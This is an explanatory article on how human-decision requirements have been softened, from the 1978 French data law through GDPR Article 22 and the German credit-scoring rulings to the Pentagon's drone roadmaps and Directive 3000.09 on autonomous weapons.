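# How legal and military requirements for human decision-making have been softened

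## What a human-decision requirement is and how it can be softened

A human-decision requirement is a binding rule that a person must make, approve or be able to review a given kind of decision. Data protection laws apply such rules to software that refuses loans, screens job applicants or calculates welfare payments, and some military policies apply them to weapons that can find and attack targets without an operator. The two best-known examples are Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

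A softening is any change in the text or interpretation of a human-decision requirement that lets less human involvement satisfy it or makes it apply to fewer decisions. A tightening is the opposite. Both terms are neutral, since a softened rule may be better than the original if the human it used to require did no good.

### The parts of a requirement

The effect of a human-decision requirement depends on which decisions it covers, how much the human must do, whether the human acts before or after the decision takes effect, who that human must be, and who may waive the requirement.

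Whether a requirement applies often depends on how serious the decision's effects are. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives examples in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The automatic refusal of an online credit application counts as a significant decision, while a video service's choice of what to recommend next usually does not. Coverage can also depend on the type of equipment. The current version of the Pentagon policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), does not apply to mines or unguided munitions.

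Policies differ in how much human involvement they require. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world and sorted them by their central phrase. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, those made with no human involvement that counts in law. Fourteen stress human discretion, letting officials depart from the software's recommendation. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, the most demanding of the three standards. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green identifies some components in them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on the software's answer. Meaningful human involvement is therefore participation by a person with the authority,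 information and time to change the result.

Canada's directive on automated decision-making, which Green quotes, requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. Other laws let the machine's decision take effect first and give the person concerned a right to ask for a human afterwards. Green found that right in twelve of the policies that restrict solely automated decisions.

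Some rules don't specify who the human must be, so any employee will do. The ICO expects someone trained to understand the system's logic and limits. For some autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review, in which top Pentagon officials must also give their approval. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive that review for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In civil law, the person affected by a decision sometimes has a power close to a waiver. Under the British rules, for example, a person's explicit consent is one of the grounds on which an organisation may let software alone make decisions based on sensitive personal data.

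Laws that require a human decision often don't specify the human's role. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person concerned, bearing liability, slowing the process down and preserving a human job. The role matters when a rule changes, because a signature at the end of a process may be enough to assign liability but useless for catching mistakes.

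### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and engineers usually describe human involvement in terms of a loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sets out the three standard categories for weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With humans out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without any human input. The Congressional Research Service matches these categories to the Pentagon's terms: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised autonomous weapons have one on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons have none.

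Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test that also works outside the military: whether the system would still produce a decision if the human were removed. If it would not, the human was in the loop and worked as a "gate". If it would, and the human could only have stopped or altered the decision, the human was on the loop and worked as a "switch". The operator is a gate under the instruction "the system acts if the operator approves" and a switch under "the system acts unless the operator objects within thirty seconds". An influential scale of automation puts arrangements like these one step apart, at levels five and six. Baum and Laux treat the step as a change in kind, because an operator who does nothing blocks the action under the first instruction and allows it under the second.

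One weakness of this vocabulary for reading legal texts is that whether a human is in the loop depends on how broadly the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues use the example of an elevator. No human is in the loop if the task is moving the car to the requested floor, since elevator operators are gone, but the passenger does most of the deciding if the task includes choosing the floor. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, makes the same point with adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop of driving the car but only on the loop of managing its speed. Anyone who wants to show that a process has a human in it can often do so by defining the process more broadly.

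The labels' other weakness is that they set no minimum quality for human involvement. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, observes that a person can be in or on the loop whether or not they are paying attention. One of his examples is C-RAM, an Army gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time to do so that some writers would class the operator as out of the loop. Human Rights Watch likewise counts a weapon as fully autonomous when human supervision is too limited to matter. By contrast, Crootof and colleagues deliberately include anyone involved in a particular decision, effective or not, because the law regularly puts ineffective people in that role. DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon should drop the loop language entirely. It is still useful for one narrow purpose, stating whether a human must approve each action or may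 only watch and intervene.

A move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" softens the requirement, because less human involvement now satisfies it, but it doesn't necessarily reduce protection. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer with a working switch may protect people better than a clerk who must press "approve" every time and does so without thinking.

### Ways to soften a rule

Softening takes several forms, and one reform can combine them.

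- A narrow reading leaves the text alone but shrinks the set of decisions it covers. A court might hold, say, that refusing a small overdraft is too minor to count as a "significant" decision.
- Rewording changes the operative phrase, for example from "an official must decide" to "an official must be able to intervene".
- An exception takes out a class of decisions, such as those to which the customer has consented, and keeps the rule for the rest.
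- A deeming clause treats a machine's output as the act of a named person or office. The statute may still provide that the minister decides, but what the computer produces is, in law, the minister's decision.
- A legislature can replace a prior human decision with later review. The machine's decision takes effect, and a human looks at it only on request. The ICO describes Britain's recent reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", in a passage that Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes.
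- A waiver lifts the rule for one case or one programme, by the decision of an official whom the rule empowers to do so.
- Postponement moves the date on which the duty starts. Until then nobody has to comply.
- Repeal removes the rule.

Several of these are hard to see from the text of the rule. A narrow reading appears in a judgment or a regulator's guidance, a waiver may be in an unpublished file, and a deeming clause can be in a different statute from the duty it makes ineffective.

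### What does not count as softening

Nominal review is routine human approval that does not affect the result. It can make a requirement worthless without any change in the law. Suppose a statute requires meaningful human involvement, and staff at a welfare office approve the computer's refusals without reading them. The office is breaking the rule, but nobody has softened it. If a regulator then announces that this approval is good enough, the regulator has softened the rule. If the statute restricts only "solely" automated decisions, however, the approval may comply with it as written, in which case nobody has broken or softened anything. Green objects that such statutes give institutions a reason to add superficial human involvement, since any nominal involvement technically takes a decision outside the restriction.

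A rule can also seem to have been softened because people were mistaken about what it required, so a new rule should be compared with the text of the old one. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, has been misread in several ways. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, said that existing department policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says "He is simply wrong." An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, similarly corrects Human Rights Watch for having called the original directive a moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service adds that the "human judgment"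 in the directive does not mean manual control of the weapon, though this "is often reported".

The directive never required an operator to approve each shot. If the Pentagon fielded a weapon that fires without such approval, the requirement would not change on that point, though it would look softened to someone who shared the colonel's belief.

The choice of text to compare also matters. DiNapoli quotes a Pentagon release, also from 2021, saying that the rules of engagement for small unmanned aircraft still required a human in the loop. Rules of engagement are orders separate from the directive, so commanders could relax them without changing it. Where a court or regulator has given a text an authoritative reading, that reading is part of the baseline, which is why a later, narrower reading can count as a softening.

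### One loan refusal under four wordings

In a hypothetical case, a bank's system scores a loan applicant at 412 and proposes a refusal because the bank lends only at 450 or above. A clerk with formal authority to overturn the refusal sees the two numbers and a button on a screen, and confirms the refusal in ten seconds. At that speed, one clerk could clear 360 files in an hour.

A second clerk might instead open the applicant's file, spend twenty minutes on the income and repayment records, and then agree with the system.

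| Wording of the rule | Does it catch the ten-second refusal? | Does it catch the twenty-minute refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts "solely automated" decisions, read literally | No | No |
| Restricts "predominantly automated" decisions | Yes | Arguable |
| Restricts decisions without "meaningful human involvement" | Yes | No |
| Gives "a right to human review afterwards" | Only if the applicant asks | Only if the applicant asks |

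The bank might object that a human made the decision because a manager chose the cutoff of 450. The ICO's guidance accepts that argument for simple rules, such as a shop deciding in advance which payment cards to take. The argument does not apply to the loan, because the score of 412 is an evaluation of the applicant, and the system made it.

Under a literal reading of "solely automated", the clerk's ten seconds of involvement are enough to take the refusal outside the rule. The ICO's older guidance, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, stated that "there must be no human involvement in the decision-making process", and the clerk was involved. The clerk is also in the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense, if no refusal goes out without the click. Regulators can close this gap by interpretation, and Green cites two European bodies that refuse to count a token gesture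 as human involvement.

"Predominantly automated" has a precedent in the European Parliament's *Personal data protection* (2013), which summarises a committee's amendments to the draft GDPR. One amendment would have barred measures with legal effects that rest "solely or predominantly on automated processing". The ten-second refusal fits that description, since the score settled the matter. The twenty-minute refusal is harder to classify because the clerk did real work, but the decision may still be predominantly automated if the score counted for more than that work. The phrase gives no way to measure how much each counted, so a bank and a regulator could argue about it for a long time.

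The ICO sets out criteria for "meaningful human involvement". The human should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, have suitable training, and take into account the data behind the decision. This must happen in every case before the bank applies the decision, so spot checks do not count. The ten-second clerk acted in time and had authority on paper, but failed the test by looking at none of the data except the score. Review time is not one of the criteria, but ten seconds is good evidence that the clerk did not meet them. In the ICO's contrasting example, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the records and then decides to issue a warning. This counts as meaningful involvement even though a machine started the process.

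Under a right to human review afterwards, the refusal stands, but the applicant can ask for a person to reconsider it, even if the clerk spent only ten seconds on it. Green objects that this puts the burden on individuals after the harm, and that many will lack the means or knowledge to use the right. If the bank refuses 1,000 people and 30 ask for a review, the other 970 get none. Where a law grants the review only to people subject to solely automated decisions, a literal reading of "solely" means that the clerk's click removes the right to review as well.

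Suppose the legislature changes the wording of the law and the bank changes nothing. If the test goes from "meaningful human involvement" to a literal "solely automated", the rule no longer covers the ten-second refusal. This is softening by rewording. If the law said "solely automated" all along, and a court that used to disregard token approvals starts to count them, the refusal also escapes the rule, this time through a narrow reading. Changing the test from a literal "solely" to "meaningful human involvement" tightens the requirement. The bank would then have to give the clerk the file and the time to read it, or accept whatever duties the law attaches to automated refusals.

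## From the French ban of 1978 to the word "solely" in the GDPR, 1978–2016

Article 22 of the GDPR goes back to a French law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and freedoms. France began work on the law after the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI in 1974, a government plan to link the state's files on individuals through a common identification number.

Article 2 of the law's final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), sets two rules for decisions that involve judging a person's behaviour. A court may not base such a decision at all on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. A public authority or a private company may not use such processing as the only basis ("seul fondement") for its decision.

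Suppose a judge considering a prisoner's early release has a computed personality profile, a psychiatrist's report and the prison record. Article 2 bars the judge from using the profile, even alongside the other two. An employer could use the same profile to reject a job applicant if something else also supported the rejection. The rule for courts thus kept such profiles away from human decision-makers. The weaker rule, from which the word "solely" in the GDPR descends, only barred decisions based on a profile alone.

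The neighbouring articles give the law's reasons. Under Article 1, computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberties. Article 3 gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Neither explains why the rule for courts is stricter.

Even the weaker rule was broad by later standards. It had no exception for contracts or consent, and it covered decisions with even minor effects. Because it was a ban, it protected people even if they never objected.

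### Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive

Few countries copied the French rule at first. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) names only Portugal in 1991 and Spain in 1992. The idea spread when the European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995, because Article 15 required every member state to put a version of it into national law.

The European Commission's first proposal, from 1990, was close to the French rule for authorities and companies. It covered administrative and private decisions that assessed a person's conduct and had an automated profile as their "sole basis". It had no equivalent of the stricter French rule for courts. An amended proposal of 1992 covered only decisions "adversely affecting" the person. The final text dropped that phrase and instead covered decisions with legal or significant effects.

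Bygrave quotes two reasons the Commission gave for the rule. In 1990 it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, which they cannot do if an institution looks only at their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The second reason concerns nominal human review, so it fits badly with a rule that covers only solely automated decisions.

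Article 15(1) gives every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions. Bygrave breaks it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone or something makes a decision.
2. The decision has legal effects on the person or significantly affects them.
3. It rests solely on automated data processing.
4. The processing is intended to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of the person, such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

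Bygrave reads "decision" broadly, as taking a stance towards a person. An organisation cannot escape the rule by calling the result a plan or a piece of advice. Software can make a decision with no human present, for instance by changing a website's advertisements to suit a visitor's browsing history. But a decision must bind its maker to some degree, meaning that the maker is likely to act on it. That left the position of credit agencies unclear, since an agency computes a score and a different company acts on it.

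The condition about effects is vaguer. Legal effects are changes to someone's rights or duties, but the directive does not explain "significantly". Bygrave concludes that the effect must be significantly adverse but need not be financial, because being judged by a machine can in some circumstances insult a person's dignity. Significance depends partly on the person's own feelings and partly on whether many others would find them reasonable. The Commission considered mailing a brochure to people selected by computer too trivial to qualify. Bygrave replies that marketing can qualify if a website charges some visitors more or hides offers from them. A decision can qualify even if it changes nothing, as when an employer runs psychometric tests and then hires none of the applicants.

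"Solely" is the hardest word to interpret. On a strict reading no decision would ever qualify, because humans write the programs. Bygrave rejects this reading because it would leave the article with no practical effect. He proposes that a decision is solely automated when a person "fails to actively exercise any real influence on the outcome". A decision formally attributed to an official would therefore still count as automated if nobody actively assessed the computer's result before it became final. The Commission's explanation of the 1992 draft supports him. It described the target as "strict application" of the system's results and added that "human judgement must have its place". One of its examples was an employer who rejects a job-seeker purely on the basis of a computerised psychological test. On this reading, the clerk who spends ten seconds on a loan refusal does not take it outside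 the rule. But neither Bygrave's paper nor the Commission's commentary bound any court, and the article itself does not define "solely".

The last condition, about personal aspects, excludes decisions that do not concern a person's character. Refusing someone credit after an automated analysis of their payment history evaluates the person, but refusing a cash machine withdrawal because the account is empty does not. Bygrave finds it hard to classify a pension decision based only on income and assets. According to a Norwegian official report of 1997, the article did not cover such a case, but he sees solid grounds for thinking that it does, because the two figures together form a rudimentary profile.

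Common practices therefore fell outside Article 15 for different reasons. The cash machine evaluated nothing personal, the brochure was trivial, and an employee took some part in most lending. Bygrave compares the right to "a house of cards" because it collapses if any one condition isn't met. He also notes that fully automated decisions of this kind still seemed far from widespread in 2000, which partly explains the small number of cases. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, later looked for case law on the article and found none.

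A decision that met all four conditions could still be lawful under one of two main exceptions. One covered decisions made in entering into or performing a contract, if the organisation granted the person's request or had suitable safeguards, such as a chance for the person to give their point of view. The other covered decisions authorised by law, again with safeguards. In practice, the contract exception meant that firms could automate approvals freely but needed safeguards for refusals. The Commission had described the same division in 1992, when it said that a lender could approve a loan on a score alone but, after a bad score, should protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its final decision until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

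Bygrave objects that an approval can also harm the person approved. A lending program might fail to consider facts that would have qualified them for a larger loan on better terms, and the applicant, pleased with the offer, would never find out. Someone might get a job through a psychometric test that failed to show they were qualified for a better one.

It was also unclear whether Article 15 created a ban or only a right to object. Belgium prohibited the decisions outright. Norway, which also adopted the European rule, gave people a right to object, and the automated decision could go ahead until they did. Bygrave considers both approaches legally adequate. In his view, even a successful objection achieved little, because the organisation only had to review its criteria critically and could keep them unchanged.

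Article 15 tightened the law in most member states, which had no such rule, but France already had a stricter one. A recital of the directive states that harmonisation must not reduce existing protection, but when France transposed the directive in 2004, it limited its rule for authorities and companies to decisions with legal effects. It also provided that a contract decision did not count as solely automated if the person had had a chance to comment. Both changes softened the 1978 rule, though the ban on profiles in court decisions remained.

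### Germany treats the credit score as preparation

Credit scoring was the obvious test for Article 15, which lists creditworthiness as an example. In Germany, credit agencies, the largest of which is SCHUFA, collect data on people's debts and payments, calculate the probability that a person will pay, and sell the result to banks, telephone companies and mail-order firms.

German law first became stricter. In 2008 the federal government proposed to amend section 6a of the Federal Data Protection Act, the national version of Article 15. The bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* (2008), added a sentence saying that a decision is "solely" automated, in particular, if no natural person has assessed the substance and based the decision on that assessment. This is close to Bygrave's reading, and it wrote into the statute that a signature alone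 is not enough. The bill also required organisations to give the main reasons for an automated decision on request.

Under other clauses, a company could use a score in deciding on a contract only if a scientifically recognised statistical method showed that the underlying data were relevant. People could ask an agency which scores it had passed on about them in the previous twelve months, and for an explanation of how each was produced that a layperson could follow. These rules took effect on 1 April 2010.

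A woman's car loan at first fell through because SCHUFA had supplied incorrect information. She then sued the agency for a fuller account of her score. According to the law firm Hunton, the dispute was about whether an agency must reveal how its formula weights different factors and how it forms the reference groups with which it compares people. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, dismissed her claim on 28 January 2014, according to the state data protection authority Datenschutz Baden-Württemberg (2014).

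According to CIPL (2024), a data policy think tank, the court reasoned that the automated part of the process only prepared data, that a person made the final decision, and that the formula was a trade secret. The distinction between preparation and decision mattered because the directive guaranteed people knowledge of the "logic involved" at least where a decision was automated in the sense of Article 15. That guarantee did not apply to a score that was only preparation.

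Suppose the score of 412 in the earlier loan example came from an agency instead of the bank's own system. Under the German reading, the agency only supplied a number, and the bank made the decision. If the bank's clerk assessed the case, the decision was not solely automated, so the applicant has no claim under the rule against either company, even if the score determined the outcome. If the clerk merely confirmed the refusal, the 2010 definition does cover the bank's decision, but the applicant would have to find out what the clerk did, and the bank could not explain a formula that the agency keeps secret.

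The judgment narrowly interpreted a text that was open on this point. No earlier court had held that a credit agency makes the decision, so it did not overturn an established reading, and the 2010 definition for banks remained in force. But it did settle the doubt in the agencies' favour. A later Bundestag paper criticised companies for releasing only aggregated data that meant little to the people concerned, and for citing business secrecy, with the court's backing, to withhold weightings and reference groups. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that scoring only prepares a decision for the purposes of Article 22, as the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF reports.

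### The three texts of the GDPR

In January 2012 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation. Viviane Reding, the commissioner in charge, wanted to extend the rules on automated decisions to profiling in general, according to a commentary on the German legal site CR-online. The commentary questioned whether targeted marketing needs the same rules as credit scoring. The main disagreement over scope was about when the law should apply. Those who saw profiling itself as the danger wanted it to apply once a company builds or uses a profile, while their critics wanted it to apply only when the profile leads to something serious, such as a refusal of credit.

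The Commission's draft was less ambitious than that description suggests. It replaced "decision" with "measure" and added prediction of a person's location, health and preferences to the list of evaluations it covered. But it kept "solely" and introduced consent as an exception.

The text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2014 went much further and would have been the strictest version of the rule since 1978. It gave people a right to object to any profiling. For profiling with legal or similarly significant effects, it kept the Parliament committee's ban on "solely or predominantly" automated processing. It also required a human assessment of such cases and an explanation of the decision reached after it.

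The Council, which represents the member states' governments, returned to "decision" and "solely" in its June 2015 text. The final regulation, adopted on 27 April 2016, keeps both words.

| | Directive, 1995 | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, 2014 | GDPR, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Decisions that evaluate personal aspects | Measures that evaluate or predict personal aspects | Profiling | Decisions, "including profiling" |
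| Degree of automation | Solely | Solely | Solely or predominantly | Solely |
| Contract exception | Request granted, or safeguards | Request granted, or safeguards | Necessary for the contract, request granted, and safeguards | Necessary for the contract, and safeguards |
| Consent exception | None | Consent | Consent | Explicit consent |
| Explanation of the particular decision | No | No | Yes, after human assessment | Only in a non-binding recital |

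The Parliament's right to an explanation partly survives in Recital 71 of the regulation's preamble, which lists among the safeguards an explanation of the decision reached "after such assessment". In the Parliament's text those words referred to the human assessment, which the final regulation no longer requires. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argue that the right's presence in an earlier draft shows that legislators deliberately left it out of the binding articles. They conclude that those articles contain only a more limited "right to be informed" about how the system works and what consequences to expect.

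When the legislators dropped "predominantly", they refused to tighten the rule but did not soften it. The Parliament's text never became law, and the rule then in force already said "solely". The threshold therefore stayed where France had set it for authorities and companies in 1978.

### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Under the rule in paragraph 1, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated ...", if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly" affects them.

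The largest change from Article 15 is that Article 22 no longer requires an evaluation of personal aspects. If "including profiling" only gives an example, the article also covers automated decisions that involve no profile, such as a fixed rule that stops a benefit when a form arrives late. That would remove one of Bygrave's four conditions and tighten the rule considerably. This reading is open to dispute, since Mendoza and Bygrave, in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, still describe the article as a limit on decisions based on profiling. The word "similarly" loosens the rule slightly, because it suggests that an effect must be about as serious as a change in someone's legal position.

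The old uncertainties about "solely" and the nature of the right remained. The regulation does not define "solely" and has no counterpart to the German sentence about substantive assessment. Recital 71 gives the example of online recruitment "without any human intervention", which favours a literal reading. Wachter and her co-authors point out that one can still read the article as either a prohibition or a right to object, a point on which Belgium and Norway had differed.

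**Paragraph 2** lists three exceptions. The rule does not apply if the decision

- is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation,
- is authorised by EU or national law that also lays down suitable safeguards, or
- rests on the person's explicit consent.

The GDPR made the contract exception stricter. The directive allowed an automated decision in the course of a contract if the company granted the person's request or offered safeguards. Under the GDPR, the decision must be necessary for the contract, and the company must provide safeguards even when it grants the request. This partly addresses Bygrave's complaint about approvals that leave people worse off than they realise. The exception for decisions authorised by law changed little, and it lets national parliaments automate whole classes of public decisions.

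Article 15 had no consent exception, so adding one clearly softened the rule. An applicant who ticks a box to agree to an automated decision gives up the protection of paragraph 1. The word "explicit" and the GDPR's general requirement that consent be freely given limit this loss, but an applicant who badly needs a loan may agree to whatever the form asks.

Paragraph 3 sets the safeguards for decisions based on contract or consent. The organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This raised the minimum, since the directive's only example of a safeguard was the chance to put one's point of view. But the timing may have changed for the worse. Bygrave had presumed that under Article 15 people must be able to state their view before the decision became final, and the Commission's "flesh and blood" study was also to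 come before the final answer. Paragraph 3 sets no such deadline, so a bank that relies on one of these two exceptions can refuse first and provide a human when the applicant asks for one. Paragraph 3 does not apply to decisions authorised by law. The authorising statute must supply its own safeguards, which need not include a human.

**Paragraph 4** restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Even where an exception applies, an automated decision may not be based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits the use for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must also be in place. The paragraph is stricter than Article 15, which had no such rule, and in one respect stricter than the Commission's draft, which would have barred only evaluations based "solely"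 on sensitive data. A company could have avoided that ban by adding a postcode to a medical record.

Enforcement became stricter too. The directive had left each country to write its own version of the rule, whereas the GDPR applies directly throughout the EU. A company that breaches Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Mendoza and Bygrave find that Article 22 on its face protects people better than Article 15 did, though they have doubts. The two texts support this finding, since the changes made the rule stricter, except for consent and perhaps the timing of the human's involvement and the word "similarly". Wachter and colleagues are more skeptical, warning that the protection may prove "toothless" because the language is imprecise and covers only a narrow range of decisions. Stricter safeguards and larger fines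 don't help a person if the decision about them falls outside paragraph 1. In 2016 the legislators had left it to regulators and courts to say how little human involvement would be enough to take a decision outside that paragraph.

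## How the Pentagon came to require "appropriate levels of human judgment", to 2012

Unlike the European restrictions on automated decisions, which began as law, American policy on human control of weapons began as predictions in planning documents. The Department of Defense had no published policy on autonomy in weapons until it issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", sounds weaker than a rule that a human must be in the loop, but it softened the requirement only if the earlier documents contained such a rule and the rule was binding.

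### Predictions in the roadmaps and the flight plan

The Pentagon's unmanned systems roadmaps were long-range plans for drones, ground robots and unmanned boats. The 2005 edition, which dealt with aircraft, listed officials' reluctance to let a machine release weapons as one of the barriers to wider use, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?*

In the *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009), the Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote that for "a significant period into the future", a human operator would keep full control of the decision to pull the trigger or launch a missile from an unmanned system. Engineers would automate much of the rest of the firing sequence, but were unlikely to automate the decision itself until the department had resolved the concerns about law, safety and rules of engagement.

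This comes close to a human-in-the-loop rule, but it is a forecast, and it includes the conditions under which human control might end. According to its introduction, the roadmap created no operational concepts, set no requirements and committed no money. Congress had asked for it as part of a push for more unmanned weapons. The defence authorisation act for 2001 set a goal of making a third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010, and the act for 2007 called for a policy that preferred unmanned systems in new purchases. One of the roadmap's goals was "appropriate levels of autonomy", which each system's military users would determine. Three years later, the directive used the same flexible phrase, "appropriate levels", for human judgment.

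The U.S. Air Force expected a larger change. Its *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that people would increasingly move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" for certain decisions, because by 2047 computers could cut the time needed to observe a situation, decide and act to millionths of a second or less. The plan listed automatic target engagement among the technologies for 2025 to 2047.

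Under the plan, machines could make lethal decisions only if political and military leaders settled some legal and ethical questions, including whether machines should have this ability at all, in what circumstances, who would be responsible for mistakes, and what limits should apply. The Air Force wanted answers soon, so that policy would guide the technology instead of following it. If leaders allowed some autonomy, commanders would set its level for each type or phase of a mission, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops, and a human monitor could override the machine at any moment.

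The Air Force's secretary and chief of staff approved the flight plan on 23 June 2009, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). The plan was a vision that the service called a "living document". Its immediate actions concerned matters such as flight simulators, new squadrons, career paths and collision avoidance, and none set a rule about who may fire. The plan was not yet doctrine, and FlightGlobal's *US Air Force to outline unmanned air system doctrine to 2047* reported that the Air Force still expected to incorporate it into doctrine. Another vision paper, the U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), superseded the plan less than five years later.

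The most precise statement came a year before the directive. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) sorted systems into four levels of autonomy:

1. Human operated: a person makes all the decisions.
2. Human delegated: the machine performs functions that a person has switched on, such as engine control.
3. Human supervised: the machine can start actions itself, within the task a person has given it.
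4. Fully autonomous: the machine turns a person's goals into tasks and performs them without human interaction.

All armed unmanned systems of the time were at level 1 for decisions to attack, meaning that a person decided both whether to use force and which specific target to hit. The department wrote that humans would keep control of both choices in unmanned systems "for the foreseeable future". It added that the United States had for decades operated defences with level 3 modes for crewed ships and installations. The expectation of human control therefore never covered those defences, in which a machine could already choose what to shoot.

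This passage appears twice in the roadmap, and both contexts suggest that it was not based on an existing rule. In one, it follows a reminder that personnel must obey the law of war. The department cited a directive by number and paragraph for that requirement, but cited nothing for human control. In the other, the passage ends a section arguing that the department needed policy guidelines, especially for autonomous systems that apply force. That section would have been the obvious place to mention a general human-in-the-loop rule if one had existed.

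The same roadmap explains why the expectation might not last. The Air Force needed 1,750 pilots to keep its target of 65 drone patrols in the air around the clock, and the department saw greater autonomy as a way to reduce that burden. It also wanted systems that could work where an enemy was jamming communications. Requiring a remote operator to approve every attack would hinder both aims.

### How the directive sorts weapons

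Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. Unlike the roadmaps, it set policy and assigned duties for the whole department, including the military services and the combatant commands that run operations. It is an internal order, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

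The directive's definitions depend on who selects the target. Selecting means determining that a particular target, or a specific group of targets, is to be attacked.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The category includes human-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected.

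Gubrud (2012) wrote *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted a broad ban on autonomous weapons. He approved of the directive counting supervised weapons as autonomous. This gives a weapon with a human on the loop the same basic status as one with the human out of the loop, so the Pentagon could not take a weapon out of the autonomous category just by giving somebody a way to stop it.

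But the semi-autonomous category is wide. The weapon may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, point them out to the operator, decide when to fire and guide itself to the target, as long as a human keeps control over which targets to attack. In Baum and Laux's terms, the human is a gate for the choice of target but not necessarily for the moment of firing.

Semi-autonomous weapons even include some homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. For these, the directive relies on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the missile's seeker will find only the intended targets when it switches on. If an operator fires such a missile at a convoy of trucks and a bus drives into the seeker's view, the missile may hit the bus, which nobody selected. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous because the definition depends on what the operator intended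 and on the precautions taken before launch.

### The "appropriate levels" clause

Paragraph 4.a requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require an operator to approve each attack. A commander's judgment also counts, and a commander may decide hours before the weapon finds a target. That judgment can also cover more than a single shot, since "the use of force" can mean a whole mission.

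The directive's glossary defines "operator", "failures" and "target selection", but neither "human judgment" nor "appropriate". In April 2013, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, which asked whether one operator managing a dozen supervised weapons at once could be exercising an appropriate level of judgment. The directive gives no way to answer that question. The two groups accepted that a concrete definition was difficult at such an early stage, but thought the Pentagon would need one if it went on to build more autonomous weapons.

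Other provisions partly specify what the clause requires. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. A weapon must complete its attack within the time the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or seek further input from the operator. Controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and they must show the system's status and provide clear steps for switching functions on and off. The services must train operators to exercise appropriate judgment and certify that they have done so.

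People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must also act with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement. The rules of engagement might require human approval for every shot, but the directive does not.

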